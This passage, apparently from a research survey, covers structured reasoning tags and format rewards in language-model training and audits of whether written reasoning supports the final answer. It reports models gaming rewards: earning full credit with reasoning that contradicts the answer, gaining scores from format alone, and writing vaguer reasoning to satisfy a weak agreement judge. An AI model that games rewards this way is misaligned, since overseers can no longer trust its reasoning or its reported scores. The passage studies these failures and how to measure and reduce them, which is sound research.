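| Three fields | 95.8% | 87.5% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 81.2% |
| Free form | 100% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% | 65.6% |

Free-form reasoning did slightly better on two tasks, and most of its overall deficit comes from the eggplant task. Each task probably had 24 attempts, judging by the percentages. If so, free-form reasoning succeeded one more time each with the spoon and the carrot, four fewer times with the cube, and 13 fewer times with the eggplant.

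The two versions may have written down different information even though they used the same annotations. Removing the subtask field from the structured version lowered its success with the eggplant to 33%, so the free-form version may have failed because it left out something similar. Unlike a chatbot, the robot also has a separate component that controls the arm using the model's internal states for the reasoning tokens. A fixed layout may make that information easier for the component to use, but a model that simply writes an answer would not have this advantage.

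Later work on images has been less favourable to fixed stages. *Will Pre-Training Ever End?* (2025) found that models trained only on structured reasoning did about as well as models trained on direct answers, or slightly worse. The paper suggests that the original models had seen too little reasoning of this kind in training. The survey *Explain Before You Answer* (2025) acknowledges the gains from methods such as LLaVA-CoT but concludes that fixed stages adapt poorly to different tasks.

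*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) shows that the measured benefit of a structured prompt can depend on the baseline. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on six sets of questions about charts. Average accuracy was 30% with an ordinary chain of thought, 49% with a structured prompt that made the model write out the chart type, the data table and its reasoning, and 63% when the model answered directly without reasoning.

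### Does structure help small models and hurt large ones?

Small models may need more guidance than large ones, but they may also be worse at following a format. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B's average over 13 tasks fell by 0.2 points with highlighting. In one task, the model copied worked examples from the prompt into its output on 16% of the questions.

Training worked better than prompting. Nguyen and colleagues trained two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on highlighted or ordinary reasoning written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. On five tasks outside the training data, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 27% after the highlighted training and 19% after the ordinary training, and Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 33% and 17%. The highlighted versions again included the rewritten question, so the tags may not explain the whole gain.

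In *ThinkPatterns-21k*, Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of structure across model sizes. They took 21,000 instructions with existing responses and had GPT-4o write five versions of the thinking that might lead to each response. One version was a free monologue. The four structured versions broke the problem into parts (decomposition), asked and answered questions (self-ask), argued two sides (self-debate), or wrote and criticised a draft (self-critic). They then trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on each version, and on the responses alone.

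The table gives each model's score on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, and on Arena-Hard, which has harder requests. Both scores show how often a language-model judge preferred the model's response to one by an older GPT-4 model, so they measure preference rather than accuracy.

| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 11.5 / 23.4 | 20.8 / 44.3 | 29.5 / 53.6 | 40.8 / 68.0 |
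| Monologue | 24.7 / 32.5 | 25.3 / 31.2 | 44.7 / 66.2 | 47.9 / 71.6 |
| Decomposition | 18.7 / 21.9 | 32.3 / 46.7 | 41.6 / 58.4 | 35.6 / 50.8 |
| Self-ask | 21.7 / 26.4 | 33.9 / 46.6 | 40.9 / 62.8 | 47.0 / 68.1 |
| Self-debate | 22.0 / 25.2 | 34.6 / 42.4 | 44.0 / 50.7 | 45.9 / 70.6 |
| Self-critic | 21.9 / 30.3 | 36.4 / 39.2 | 43.9 / 62.0 | 47.4 / 71.4 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can benefit from most kinds of structure, while the 32B model does better without it. The claim about smaller models holds when structure is compared with no thinking, at least on AlpacaEval 2. But the 3B and 14B models did better with the free monologue than with any structured pattern. Structure beat the monologue only at 7B, where the monologue did unusually badly on Arena-Hard. A real effect of size that appears at 7B should also appear at 3B.

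The second part rests on a single pattern, decomposition. At 32B, the decomposition model scored well below the model trained without thinking, but the other three structured patterns matched or exceeded that model and came close to the monologue. Short responses may explain some of the loss. On AlpacaEval 2, the judge preferred the decomposition model's responses 25% of the time before adjustment for length and 36% after.

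The experiment used the same instructions and final responses throughout and kept the thinking roughly equal in length, averaging between 1,218 and 1,487 tokens. The content of the thinking still differed, because criticising a draft is different work from splitting a problem into parts, so the comparison tests ways of thinking more than labels. GPT-4o also had the final response when it wrote the thinking, so the models learned from reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance. A pattern that looks weak in this test might work better if the training examples came from real attempts to solve the problem.

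## Training experiments: rewarding models for using tags

The models in the last few experiments learned a layout by imitating finished examples. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts and a program scores them. For questions with a checkable answer, each round of training has three steps:

1. The model writes several outputs for the same question.
2. A program gives each output a reward, for example one point for the correct answer and one point for using the required tags. The point for the tags is the format reward.
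3. The training software adjusts the model so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

### Four attempts at one problem

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, turns each reward into an "advantage", which sets how strongly the update favours or discourages an output:

```
  advantage = (reward - mean reward of the group)
              / standard deviation of the group's rewards
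```

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the cafeteria problem, and the program can find the answer with or without tags:

| Output | Accuracy reward | Format reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound steps in tags, answer 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B: "3 + 6 = 10" in tags, answer 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| C: "23 - 2 = 21" in tags, answer 27 | 0 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| D: sound steps without tags, answer 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 |

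A and B earn the same reward even though B's reasoning contradicts its answer, so these rewards do nothing to keep the reasoning consistent with the answer. The update also discourages D, a correct solution, just as much as C, a wrong one.

If the program reads the answer only from the answer tags, D loses its accuracy point too. The advantages become +0.90, +0.90, -0.30 and -1.51, so the update discourages the sound solution five times as strongly as the wrong one. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) describes a current method that scores responses this way. It rewards the tags, penalizes extra text after them, and reads the answer only from the answer tags.

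Under this formula, a format reward has no effect if all four outputs use the tags. Each output gets the same extra point, so the mean rises by one point and the advantages don't change. If all four answers are wrong, only the tags can distinguish the outputs, so the update teaches only the layout.

### DeepSeek-R1: tagged but hard to read

The best-known model trained with a format reward is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) later described its training in a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

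DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a base model using only reinforcement learning. The prompt template described a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a question and then answers it. It specified that the reasoning go between "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags. Guo and colleagues gave no instructions about how to reason because they wanted to see what the model would develop by itself.

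The accuracy reward depended on the final answer, or on test cases if the task was to write a program. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between think tags, and the two rewards had equal weight. The model wrote 16 outputs per question. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. These scores compare the model before and after the whole training, so they do not show what the tags contributed.

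The tags marked where R1-Zero's reasoning was, but Guo and colleagues report that the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The part after the reasoning contained only the final answer, so readers who skipped the reasoning got no explanation. Training on one layout also did not make the model good at following others. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as format requests.

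For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and first trained it on several thousand curated examples. These came from R1-Zero's outputs, filtered for correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek then instructed another model to write a short solution to follow the reasoning, showing the key steps, adding no new ones and putting the final answer in a box. DeepSeek chose first-person reasoning because users found it more engaging, but warned that this style might lead users to trust the model without good reason.

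DeepSeek also added a reward for language consistency during reinforcement learning:

```
  language reward = words in the target language / all words
                    (counted in the chain of thought)
```

If 90 of 100 words are in the right language, the reward is 0.9. Like the format reward, it does not depend on whether the reasoning is correct. To measure its effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language mixing got worse during training without the reward. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics accuracy was about the same, and coding accuracy fell slightly. DeepSeek plots these scores but does not state the size of the drop.

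Guo and colleagues also report scores for each stage of R1's training:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| After the curated examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| After training on a larger set of examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
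| Final R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

The final model matched R1-Zero on AIME and followed instructions far better, but it did worse on the science questions and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 78.8% compared with R1-Zero's 88.1%. Readable reasoning may have reduced accuracy on these tests, but the two models also differed in their training data and in the length of each training stage, so the cause can't be determined from the table.

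### When a format reward slows learning

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied the same kind of training to ten smaller base models. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with nothing for format. For comparison, they also trained two models with a reward of -1 for any output that broke a format rule, such as the requirement to put the final answer in a box.

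Training collapsed for Llama-3.1-8B under the penalty. Its outputs quickly became longer, but its accuracy did not improve. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and learned normally at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models cannot yet follow the format, so the penalty applies to many correct attempts. In the four-output example, A and B would get 1, C would get 0 and D would get -1 under the penalty. Each reward is one point lower than under the scoring that reads only the answer tags, so the advantages are identical and the update again discourages D, the sound solution, most.

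This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which rarely broke the format at the start. Long attempts may have broken the format more often, for example by reaching the length limit before the answer. The penalty would then have favoured short reasoning. Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers found that, even without a format reward, complex prompts made training unstable for models that were poor at following instructions. They therefore used simpler prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models.

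A format reward can also teach a model to avoid useful but risky behaviour. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos and let it take actions during its reasoning. If the model made a formatting error in an action, it received no reward. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped taking actions and just answered, since even a random guess earned the format reward.

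Suppose, for illustration, that a guess is right 25% of the time and never breaks the format. An attempt with actions breaks the format half the time, and is right 60% of the time when it follows the format.

| Strategy | Average reward with a format reward | Average reward without one |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Take actions | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Taking actions gives more correct answers, but with the format reward, guessing pays better.

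The format reward may make no difference if the model can already use the tags. *STVG-R1* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model for images and video, with and without this reward, and the training curves were nearly identical. The paper attributes this to the model's existing ability to handle think and answer tags. The result is consistent with the GRPO formula, in which the format point has no effect when every output in the group earns it.

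In other cases a format reward helps. The agent in *Learning to Explore* (2026) has to mark its exploration and update its memory in a set structure, and without a format reward it failed to do so consistently. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards, with three training runs for each. Partial credit for overlapping words plus a format reward did best in two of the runs, and its results varied least. Partial credit alone did best in the third, with the highest score of any run. Rewarding only exact matches did worst every time, so how the answer was scored had a more consistent effect than the format reward.

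The harm is therefore best documented for strict penalties and for models that often break the format at the start.

### Does the accuracy reward already teach the format?

Some developers leave out the format reward because a broken format already loses the reward for the answer. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, built their training this way. Their model reasons in rounds. At the end of each round it writes a summary, and in the next it sees only the question and that summary. The reward for an attempt that ends after n rounds, with a limit of L, is:

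```
  reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0)
           x (1 - ((n - 1) / L)^2)
```

With a limit of five rounds, a correct answer earns 1 after one round and 0.84 after three. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the model followed the format. The reward has no separate term for format, and adding one would be largely redundant, because an invalid format ends the attempt, normally before the model has answered. *FrameThinker* gives the same reason for dropping its format reward, since a malformed action stops the run and forfeits the accuracy reward.

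In the four-output example, this means reading the answer only from the answer tags and giving no reward for the tags themselves. A and B would still earn equal rewards, of 1 each. C would earn 0 because its tags would no longer be rewarded. D would also earn 0, because it would still lose reward for its missing tags.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the model must sometimes produce the format already, because if no output in the group has a readable answer, all rewards are zero and the model learns nothing. Yan and colleagues met this condition by first training their model on examples of the format. Second, the program must be unable to find the answer without the format. It could read a boxed answer without any think tags around the reasoning, for instance, so the accuracy reward alone might not teach a model to use think tags. This may also be why the agent in *Learning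 to Explore* needed a format reward for its memory updates.

### The same final score, but different gains

Researchers usually measure the effect of training by comparing the trained model with the base model. If the base model scores badly because it does not use the expected format, the score gain from learning the format looks like better reasoning.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested untrained models with three prompts: DeepSeek's template, a Qwen template that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and the question alone. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

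| Untrained model | DeepSeek's template | Qwen's template | Bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.9% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 26.5% | 38.2% |

The larger model could clearly solve many of the problems, but it scored zero with think and answer tags. The template may have disrupted its reasoning, or the scoring program may have found no answer in the expected place. However, DeepSeek's template helped Llama and DeepSeek base models by making them more likely to answer a question instead of just continuing the text.

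Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with each prompt. Given suitable training questions, it reached about 40% with all three, a gain of about 32 points with DeepSeek's template, 16 with Qwen's and 7 with the bare question. With DeepSeek's template, training on a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroyed an ability that the training then had to rebuild.

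The size of a published gain also depends on the baseline. Zeng and colleagues' trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 80.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, about 17 points above the 63.6% they measured for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% for the same untrained model with the bare question and 50.6% with Qwen's template. Against those baselines, the gain would be about 11 or 30 points. These comparisons are rough because the two groups used different test settings.

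### Scoring the same outputs twice

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a reported gain comes from the position of the answer. Lyu compared four trained models, three of them from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, with their three base models, which had 7 billion parameters each. Two of the trained models shared a base model. All the models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects other than the mathematics used in training. Lyu then scored the same outputs with several publicly available programs and with a new one that accepts an answer either in a box or clearly stated in the text.

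The table shows how much Qwen2.5-7B appeared to gain from training on 500 school science questions.

| Where the program looks for the answer | Measured gain in points |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | +30.6 |
| In a box or clearly stated in the text (Lyu's program) | +9.8 |
| In a box, then for any letter in the text | +1.0 |
| Only on a line that begins with "Answer:" | -1.8 |

The untrained model often ended with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B", while the trained model put B in a box. When B is correct, a program that checks only boxes marks only the trained model's answer as right. Even 9.8 points overstates the difference between the models, because Lyu's program missed some answers that the untrained model had written out in full.

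Across the four pairs and three sets of questions, the public programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points and Lyu's program measured 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. When language models read a sample of the outputs in place of Lyu's program, that share was 77%.

The *SimpleRL-Zoo* models were trained without a format reward, so rewarding correct answers was apparently enough to make them box their answers more often. This supports the view that models can learn a layout from the accuracy reward, so leaving out the format reward does not prevent the measurement problem.

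The 82% figure does not apply to training in general. It is also not an estimate for published scores, because Lyu wrote the prompts and used some of the scoring programs on tests their developers had not intended them for. In mathematics, both the untrained and the trained models boxed nearly every answer that Lyu's program could read, and format added almost nothing to the gain measured by the programs that read only boxes. On the multiple-choice questions, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain for a model with 32 billion parameters, whose untrained version already boxed its answers when asked.

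Other researchers have found baselines that were too low. Lyu cites an essay by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who checked seven reinforcement learning papers. Most of the papers reported scores for the models before training that were lower than the official scores, partly because of how answers were formatted and parsed.

### Rewarding the format alone

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) tested what a model gains from format by rewarding only format in training on mathematics problems. For the first 15 training steps, accuracy rose as fast with this reward as with a reward for correct answers. The paper attributes about 85% of the improvement in this phase to learning the format. After that, the model with the format reward barely improved, even after 100 steps.

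Shao and colleagues reported a similar result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to Lyu, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B just for producing a boxed answer raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards do not favour any format, so learning the format cannot fully explain gains of this kind.

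Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. One suspected cause of Qwen's gains is that it had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with such rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests instead that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in their models, prompts and training settings.

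*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoided leaked test questions by generating new arithmetic problems. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random or wrong rewards produced small, unstable gains at most, which the paper attributes to the model learning the format.

Longer training can improve more than formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a strict score, which counts correct answers only in the trained format, and a lenient score, which also counts correct answers outside it. In short training runs, most of the change was in formatting. When training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to stop, the lenient score rose from 30% to 41%. Because that score does not depend on the tags, the paper treats the rise as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

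## Audits and interventions: does the answer follow from the written reasoning?

A reward for correct answers in the right tags does not keep the reasoning consistent with the answer, as the cafeteria example showed. Some researchers have audited how often the two disagree by comparing the conclusion in the reasoning section with the content of the answer tag. Others have intervened by editing the reasoning or adding a hint and recording how the answer changes.

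### How a judge compares the reasoning with the answer

Most audits use a second language model as the judge, because there are too many outputs for people to read. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, had GPT-5 take three steps for each output:

1. Find the final conclusion in the text between the think tags.
2. Copy the answer from the answer tag.
3. Decide whether the two mean the same thing.

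The judge doesn't need the correct answer. When GPT-5 judged test outputs, its prompt left out the correct answer and instructed it to report only what the model had written.

This procedure does not check most of the reasoning. If a model misreads the cafeteria problem, concludes that 27 apples are left and answers 27, the output counts as consistent. An output that calculates 3 + 6 = 10, then states that 9 apples are left and answers 9, also counts as consistent.

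Studies also differ in how they treat reasoning that reaches no conclusion. Cao and colleagues define it as inconsistent, but they seem not to have always counted it that way. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems with images, one table gives a mismatch rate of 16%, while the categories in another add up to 61%, probably because the higher figure includes outputs in which GPT-5 found no conclusion. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

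Judges also make mistakes. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 judgments in which more than 90% of flagged outputs really contained a mismatch (precision) and more than 85% of real mismatches were flagged (recall).

In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) tested judges on 60 transcripts, after editing many of them to introduce a mismatch. Claude Opus 4.6 had 96% precision and 71% recall, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 73% and 63%. Opus put none of the five transcripts with self-contradictory reasoning in the right category, though it may have flagged some under another label. Precision may be lower in practice, because more than half of the test transcripts contained a mismatch, and false alarms make up a larger share of flagged transcripts when mismatches are rarer.

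### Agreement before and after training

Several studies have found that the reasoning and the answer agree less often when training rewards only correct answers and the required format. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and video. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained the text-only Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from law and medical exams. The table shows the share of outputs in which the reasoning and the answer did not match.

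| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images (Huang and colleagues) | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| Video (Huang and colleagues) | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Law, text only (Lin and colleagues) | 7.7% | 30.7% |
| Medicine, text only (Lin and colleagues) | 11.3% | 18.7% |

The changes for images and video are small. Huang and colleagues also had human experts check 50 outputs per test. The number of consistent outputs fell only slightly, from 44 to 41 in mathematics and from 43 to 41 for video.

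The increase is much larger in law. Accuracy on the same questions doubled, from 29% to 59%, so the training would have seemed a clear success if judged by accuracy alone.

Longer training can make a model's answers less consistent with its written reasoning. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, tracked Qwen2.5-VL-7B during training that rewarded only correct answers. The share of inconsistent outputs rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. In one example, the model derived X = -11 in its reasoning but answered 10, and it received the full reward because 10 was correct.

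Average accuracy on five tests rose from 51% to 54% over the whole run. Jia and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that counts a correct answer only if the reasoning supports it. This score peaked at about 51% between steps 20 and 30 and fell to 47% by the end. The rate of correct but unsupported answers started higher in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter model, and it rose in both.

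Most of this evidence comes from models that read images, which may have more ways to reach an answer without using the written steps. But the law results show that mismatches can also become common in text-only models.

Santano provides text-only rates for the newer models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. On open-ended moral questions, the judge flagged about 1% of outputs from DeepSeek and Gemini and 10% of those from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about the models' own nature and training, the rates ranged from 2% to 26%. Gemini had the highest rate, on questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from.

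In most of these cases, the judge found the reasoning missing or too thin to support the answer. Few were open contradictions. One DeepSeek transcript had an empty reasoning section, and Gemini's interface provided only a summary of its reasoning, so some of the missing support may have been in text that Santano could not see. Santano suggests that models treat reasoning as a formality when they only have to pick a letter. The multiple-choice questions may also have needed less reasoning. One asked whether the model could carry over a chess strategy from one conversation to another.

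None of these audits compared tagged with untagged reasoning. They show that tags do not prevent mismatches, but not whether tags cause them.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Lin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mismatch in multiple-choice questions. In an invented example, a question asks which of these numbers are multiples of 3: (A) 9, (B) 12, (C) 14, (D) 20. The correct answer is A and B.

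| Kind of mismatch | What the reasoning concludes | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Over-exclusion | None of the four is a multiple of 3 | A, B |
| Over-selection | 9, 12 and 14 are multiples of 3 | A, B |
| Dissociated answer | 9 and 12 are multiples of 3 | D |

In over-exclusion, the model rules out every option and then picks some of them anyway. In over-selection, it accepts several options but reports only some. A dissociated answer is unrelated to the options the model accepted in its reasoning. In this example, the first two outputs would receive the full reward for a correct answer despite their faulty reasoning, while the third would receive nothing even though its reasoning is sound.

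During training on the law questions, over-selection and dissociated answers became much more common, while over-exclusion increased only slightly. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model became more reluctant to rule out wrong options.

A mismatch between the written reasoning and the answer is a useful warning sign, but it does not prove that the answer is wrong. After standard training on the law questions, 65% of the answers that matched their reasoning were correct, compared with 44% of those that didn't.

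### Is the reasoning or the answer right?

Studies differ on whether the reasoning or the answer is more likely to be right when the two disagree. Huang and colleagues examined Video-R1-7B, another model trained with answer rewards, on questions about videos. The reasoning was right and the answer wrong in 18.4% of its outputs, while the reverse was true in only 2.5%.

Cao and colleagues found the opposite in four Qwen models trained on images. In one example, the model had to decide whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. Its reasoning concluded that the trailer was closer, but it answered "traffic cone", which was correct. On a set of visual puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a correct answer that contradicted its reasoning in 12.9% of outputs, and a wrong answer that contradicted its reasoning in 3.6%.

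Part of this disagreement may come from the definitions. If reasoning with no conclusion counts as inconsistent, Cao and colleagues' comparison favours the answer, because only the answer can be right in such cases. The tasks also differ. A model may identify the closer object without written steps, whereas a question about a video may require it to combine several events. A developer therefore can't resolve a mismatch between reasoning and answer with a general rule such as "trust the reasoning".

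### Rewarding agreement

The usual remedy is to add a reward for agreement during training. Huang and colleagues do this by testing the reasoning a second time. After the model has answered a multiple-choice question, the software shuffles the options, gives the model its own reasoning again and asks for a new answer. The extra reward depends on both answers:

| Result | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Both answers right | 1 |
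| One right, one wrong | 0.9 |
| The same wrong answer twice | 0.3 |
| Two different wrong answers | 0 |

An output with sound reasoning but a wrong first answer can therefore still earn most of the extra reward if the model answers correctly the second time. But an output with a lucky first answer can earn the same 0.9, so the reward is only slightly higher for stable reasoning than for luck.

Cao and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that the reasoning supports the answer. It agreed with GPT-5's labels 87% of the time. They did not simply add this probability to the other rewards. They calculated a separate advantage for it, and then combined the two:

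```
  advantage = a x (task reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
            + b x (agreement reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
```

The task reward covers the correct answer and the format, each mean and standard deviation refers to the reward on the same line, and a and b are fixed weights. Keeping the rewards separate matters late in training, when all outputs in a group are often correct and differences in agreement would dominate the update if the rewards were summed. On a test of visual perception, the summed reward led to a lower mismatch rate than the separate rewards (1.2% vs. 7.4%), but also to lower accuracy (76.1% vs. 78.2%).

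Lin and colleagues first briefly rewarded the model for discussing one option at a time, which made its verdicts easier to find. They then used an untrained 7-billion-parameter model as a judge to read the reasoning and list the options the reasoning endorsed. The model being trained lost reward if the list differed from its answer or if the judge couldn't find clear verdicts.

The next table compares training with and without these rewards. Cao and colleagues' figures are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lin and colleagues' full method also rearranges the training questions, so the table uses their version without that change.

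| Questions | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Mismatches without | Mismatches with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images (Huang and colleagues) | 70.4% | 71.5% | 18.7% | 12.5% |
| Video (Huang and colleagues) | 60.8% | 65.6% | 20.3% | 17.2% |
| Competition mathematics with images (Cao and colleagues) | 13.0% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Visual puzzles (Cao and colleagues) | 76.1% | 76.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
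| Law, text only (Lin and colleagues) | 58.5% | 56.3% | 30.7% | 6.2% |
| Medicine, text only (Lin and colleagues) | 63.6% | 62.3% | 18.7% | 10.7% |

Mismatches became less common in every row, but accuracy fell slightly in law and medicine. Lin and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 7.5 points for their full method, but this measure counts a correct answer only if it matches the written reasoning. Ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two subjects, was almost unchanged, at 61.3% compared with 61.1%.

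Across Cao and colleagues' four models and five tests, the agreement reward reduced mismatches in 17 of 20 comparisons and raised accuracy in 15. The two did not always improve together. On the visual puzzles, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, although its reasoning almost never supported its answer, with or without the reward.

Jia and colleagues adjust the reward only for correct answers, based on how their reasoning ranks. The model attempts each question eight times, and a judge compares the reasoning of the correct attempts. Each correct attempt earns one point for every other correct attempt ranked below it and half a point for every tie. Its score is its total points divided by the number of other correct attempts. The final reward is the ordinary 1 for a correct answer plus the difference between this score and the group's average.

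In the cafeteria example, suppose the only correct attempts are the sound solution and the one with "3 + 6 = 10". If the judge ranks the sound solution higher, their scores are 1 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives +0.5 and -0.5, and adding the reward of 1 for a correct answer gives totals of 1.5 and 0.5. The ranking separates two outputs that would earn the same under an answer-only reward, while a correct answer still always earns more than a wrong one, which gets 0.

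With this method, average accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 53.6% for answer-only rewards. The share of outputs with a correct answer but inconsistent reasoning fell from 6.2% to 1.2%. When the judge scored each attempt separately, accuracy was only 53.8%, and its scores varied more when it evaluated the same outputs several times.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Training for agreement can also produce outputs in which the reasoning and the answer are both wrong. On competition mathematics with images, Cao and colleagues' method raised the share of consistent and correct outputs from 9% to 15%, and the share of consistent but wrong outputs from 30% to 54%. Most of the newly consistent outputs were therefore wrong, though they may still be more useful to a reader, who can at least see how the model reached its answer.

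The reasoning can remain weak even when the answer is right. Before training, the model observed that the traffic cone looked smaller than the trailer and took this as a sign that the cone was farther away. After training, it made the same observation but cited the cone's size as evidence that the cone was closer, which matched its answer.

The choice of judge affects the result too. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini, mismatches on the visual perception test fell from 7.4% to 6.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 75.3%. The share of outputs that were consistent but wrong rose from 19% to 22%.

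Training with a weak judge can lead a model to write less. Lin and colleagues used the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as the reference and measured how many mismatches smaller models detected. A model with 0.5 billion parameters found 21%, one with 1.5 billion found 40% and one with 7 billion found 94%. When the 1.5-billion model served as the judge during training, the trained model's reasoning became simpler and more superficial. The same happened with the 7-billion judge when the researchers skipped the first training stage, in which the model learns to discuss each option. Short, vague reasoning contains few claims that could conflict with the answer, so the model can earn the agreement reward without reasoning well.

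### Correct steps with a wrong last line

An audit can show that the reasoning and the answer match, but not that the model used the reasoning to find the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this by giving models a question together with a finished chain of thought and asking for the answer. The steps were correct, but the last line stated a wrong result. For the cafeteria problem, such a chain could look like this:

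```
  The cafeteria used 20 of its 23 apples, which left 3.
  It then bought 6 more, and 3 + 6 = 9.
  The answer is 8.
```

A model that relies on the steps should answer 9, and one that relies on the last line should answer 8. Garcia used GSM8K problems and open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Followed the wrong line | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
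| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

Some of the 7B models almost always followed the wrong line, while the 32B model almost never did. But Garcia used more than one chain format, so the rows differ in more than size. In the format used for the 32B model, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time and Qwen 2.5-14B 6%. This decline with size is still large, but less extreme than in the table. The 100% rate also comes from scoring that ignored minus signs the model added to its answers. Strict scoring gave 30%, although accuracy was close to zero either way. Garcia tested no model as large as the leading ones of December 2026.

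The steps did have some influence. In another experiment, Garcia combined correct and incorrect steps with correct and incorrect last lines. The table shows the accuracy of two models.

| Steps | Last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Wrong steps barely affected accuracy when the last line was correct. The steps did influence the answers, though, because correct steps raised accuracy by 30 points or more when the last line was wrong.

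### Deleting or moving the answer line

These results affect a common method of studying faithfulness. Researchers insert errors into different parts of a reasoning chain and measure how much accuracy falls, assuming that errors in the important steps do the most damage. When Garcia did this with Qwen 2.5-3B, errors in the last third of the chains cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third had almost no effect.

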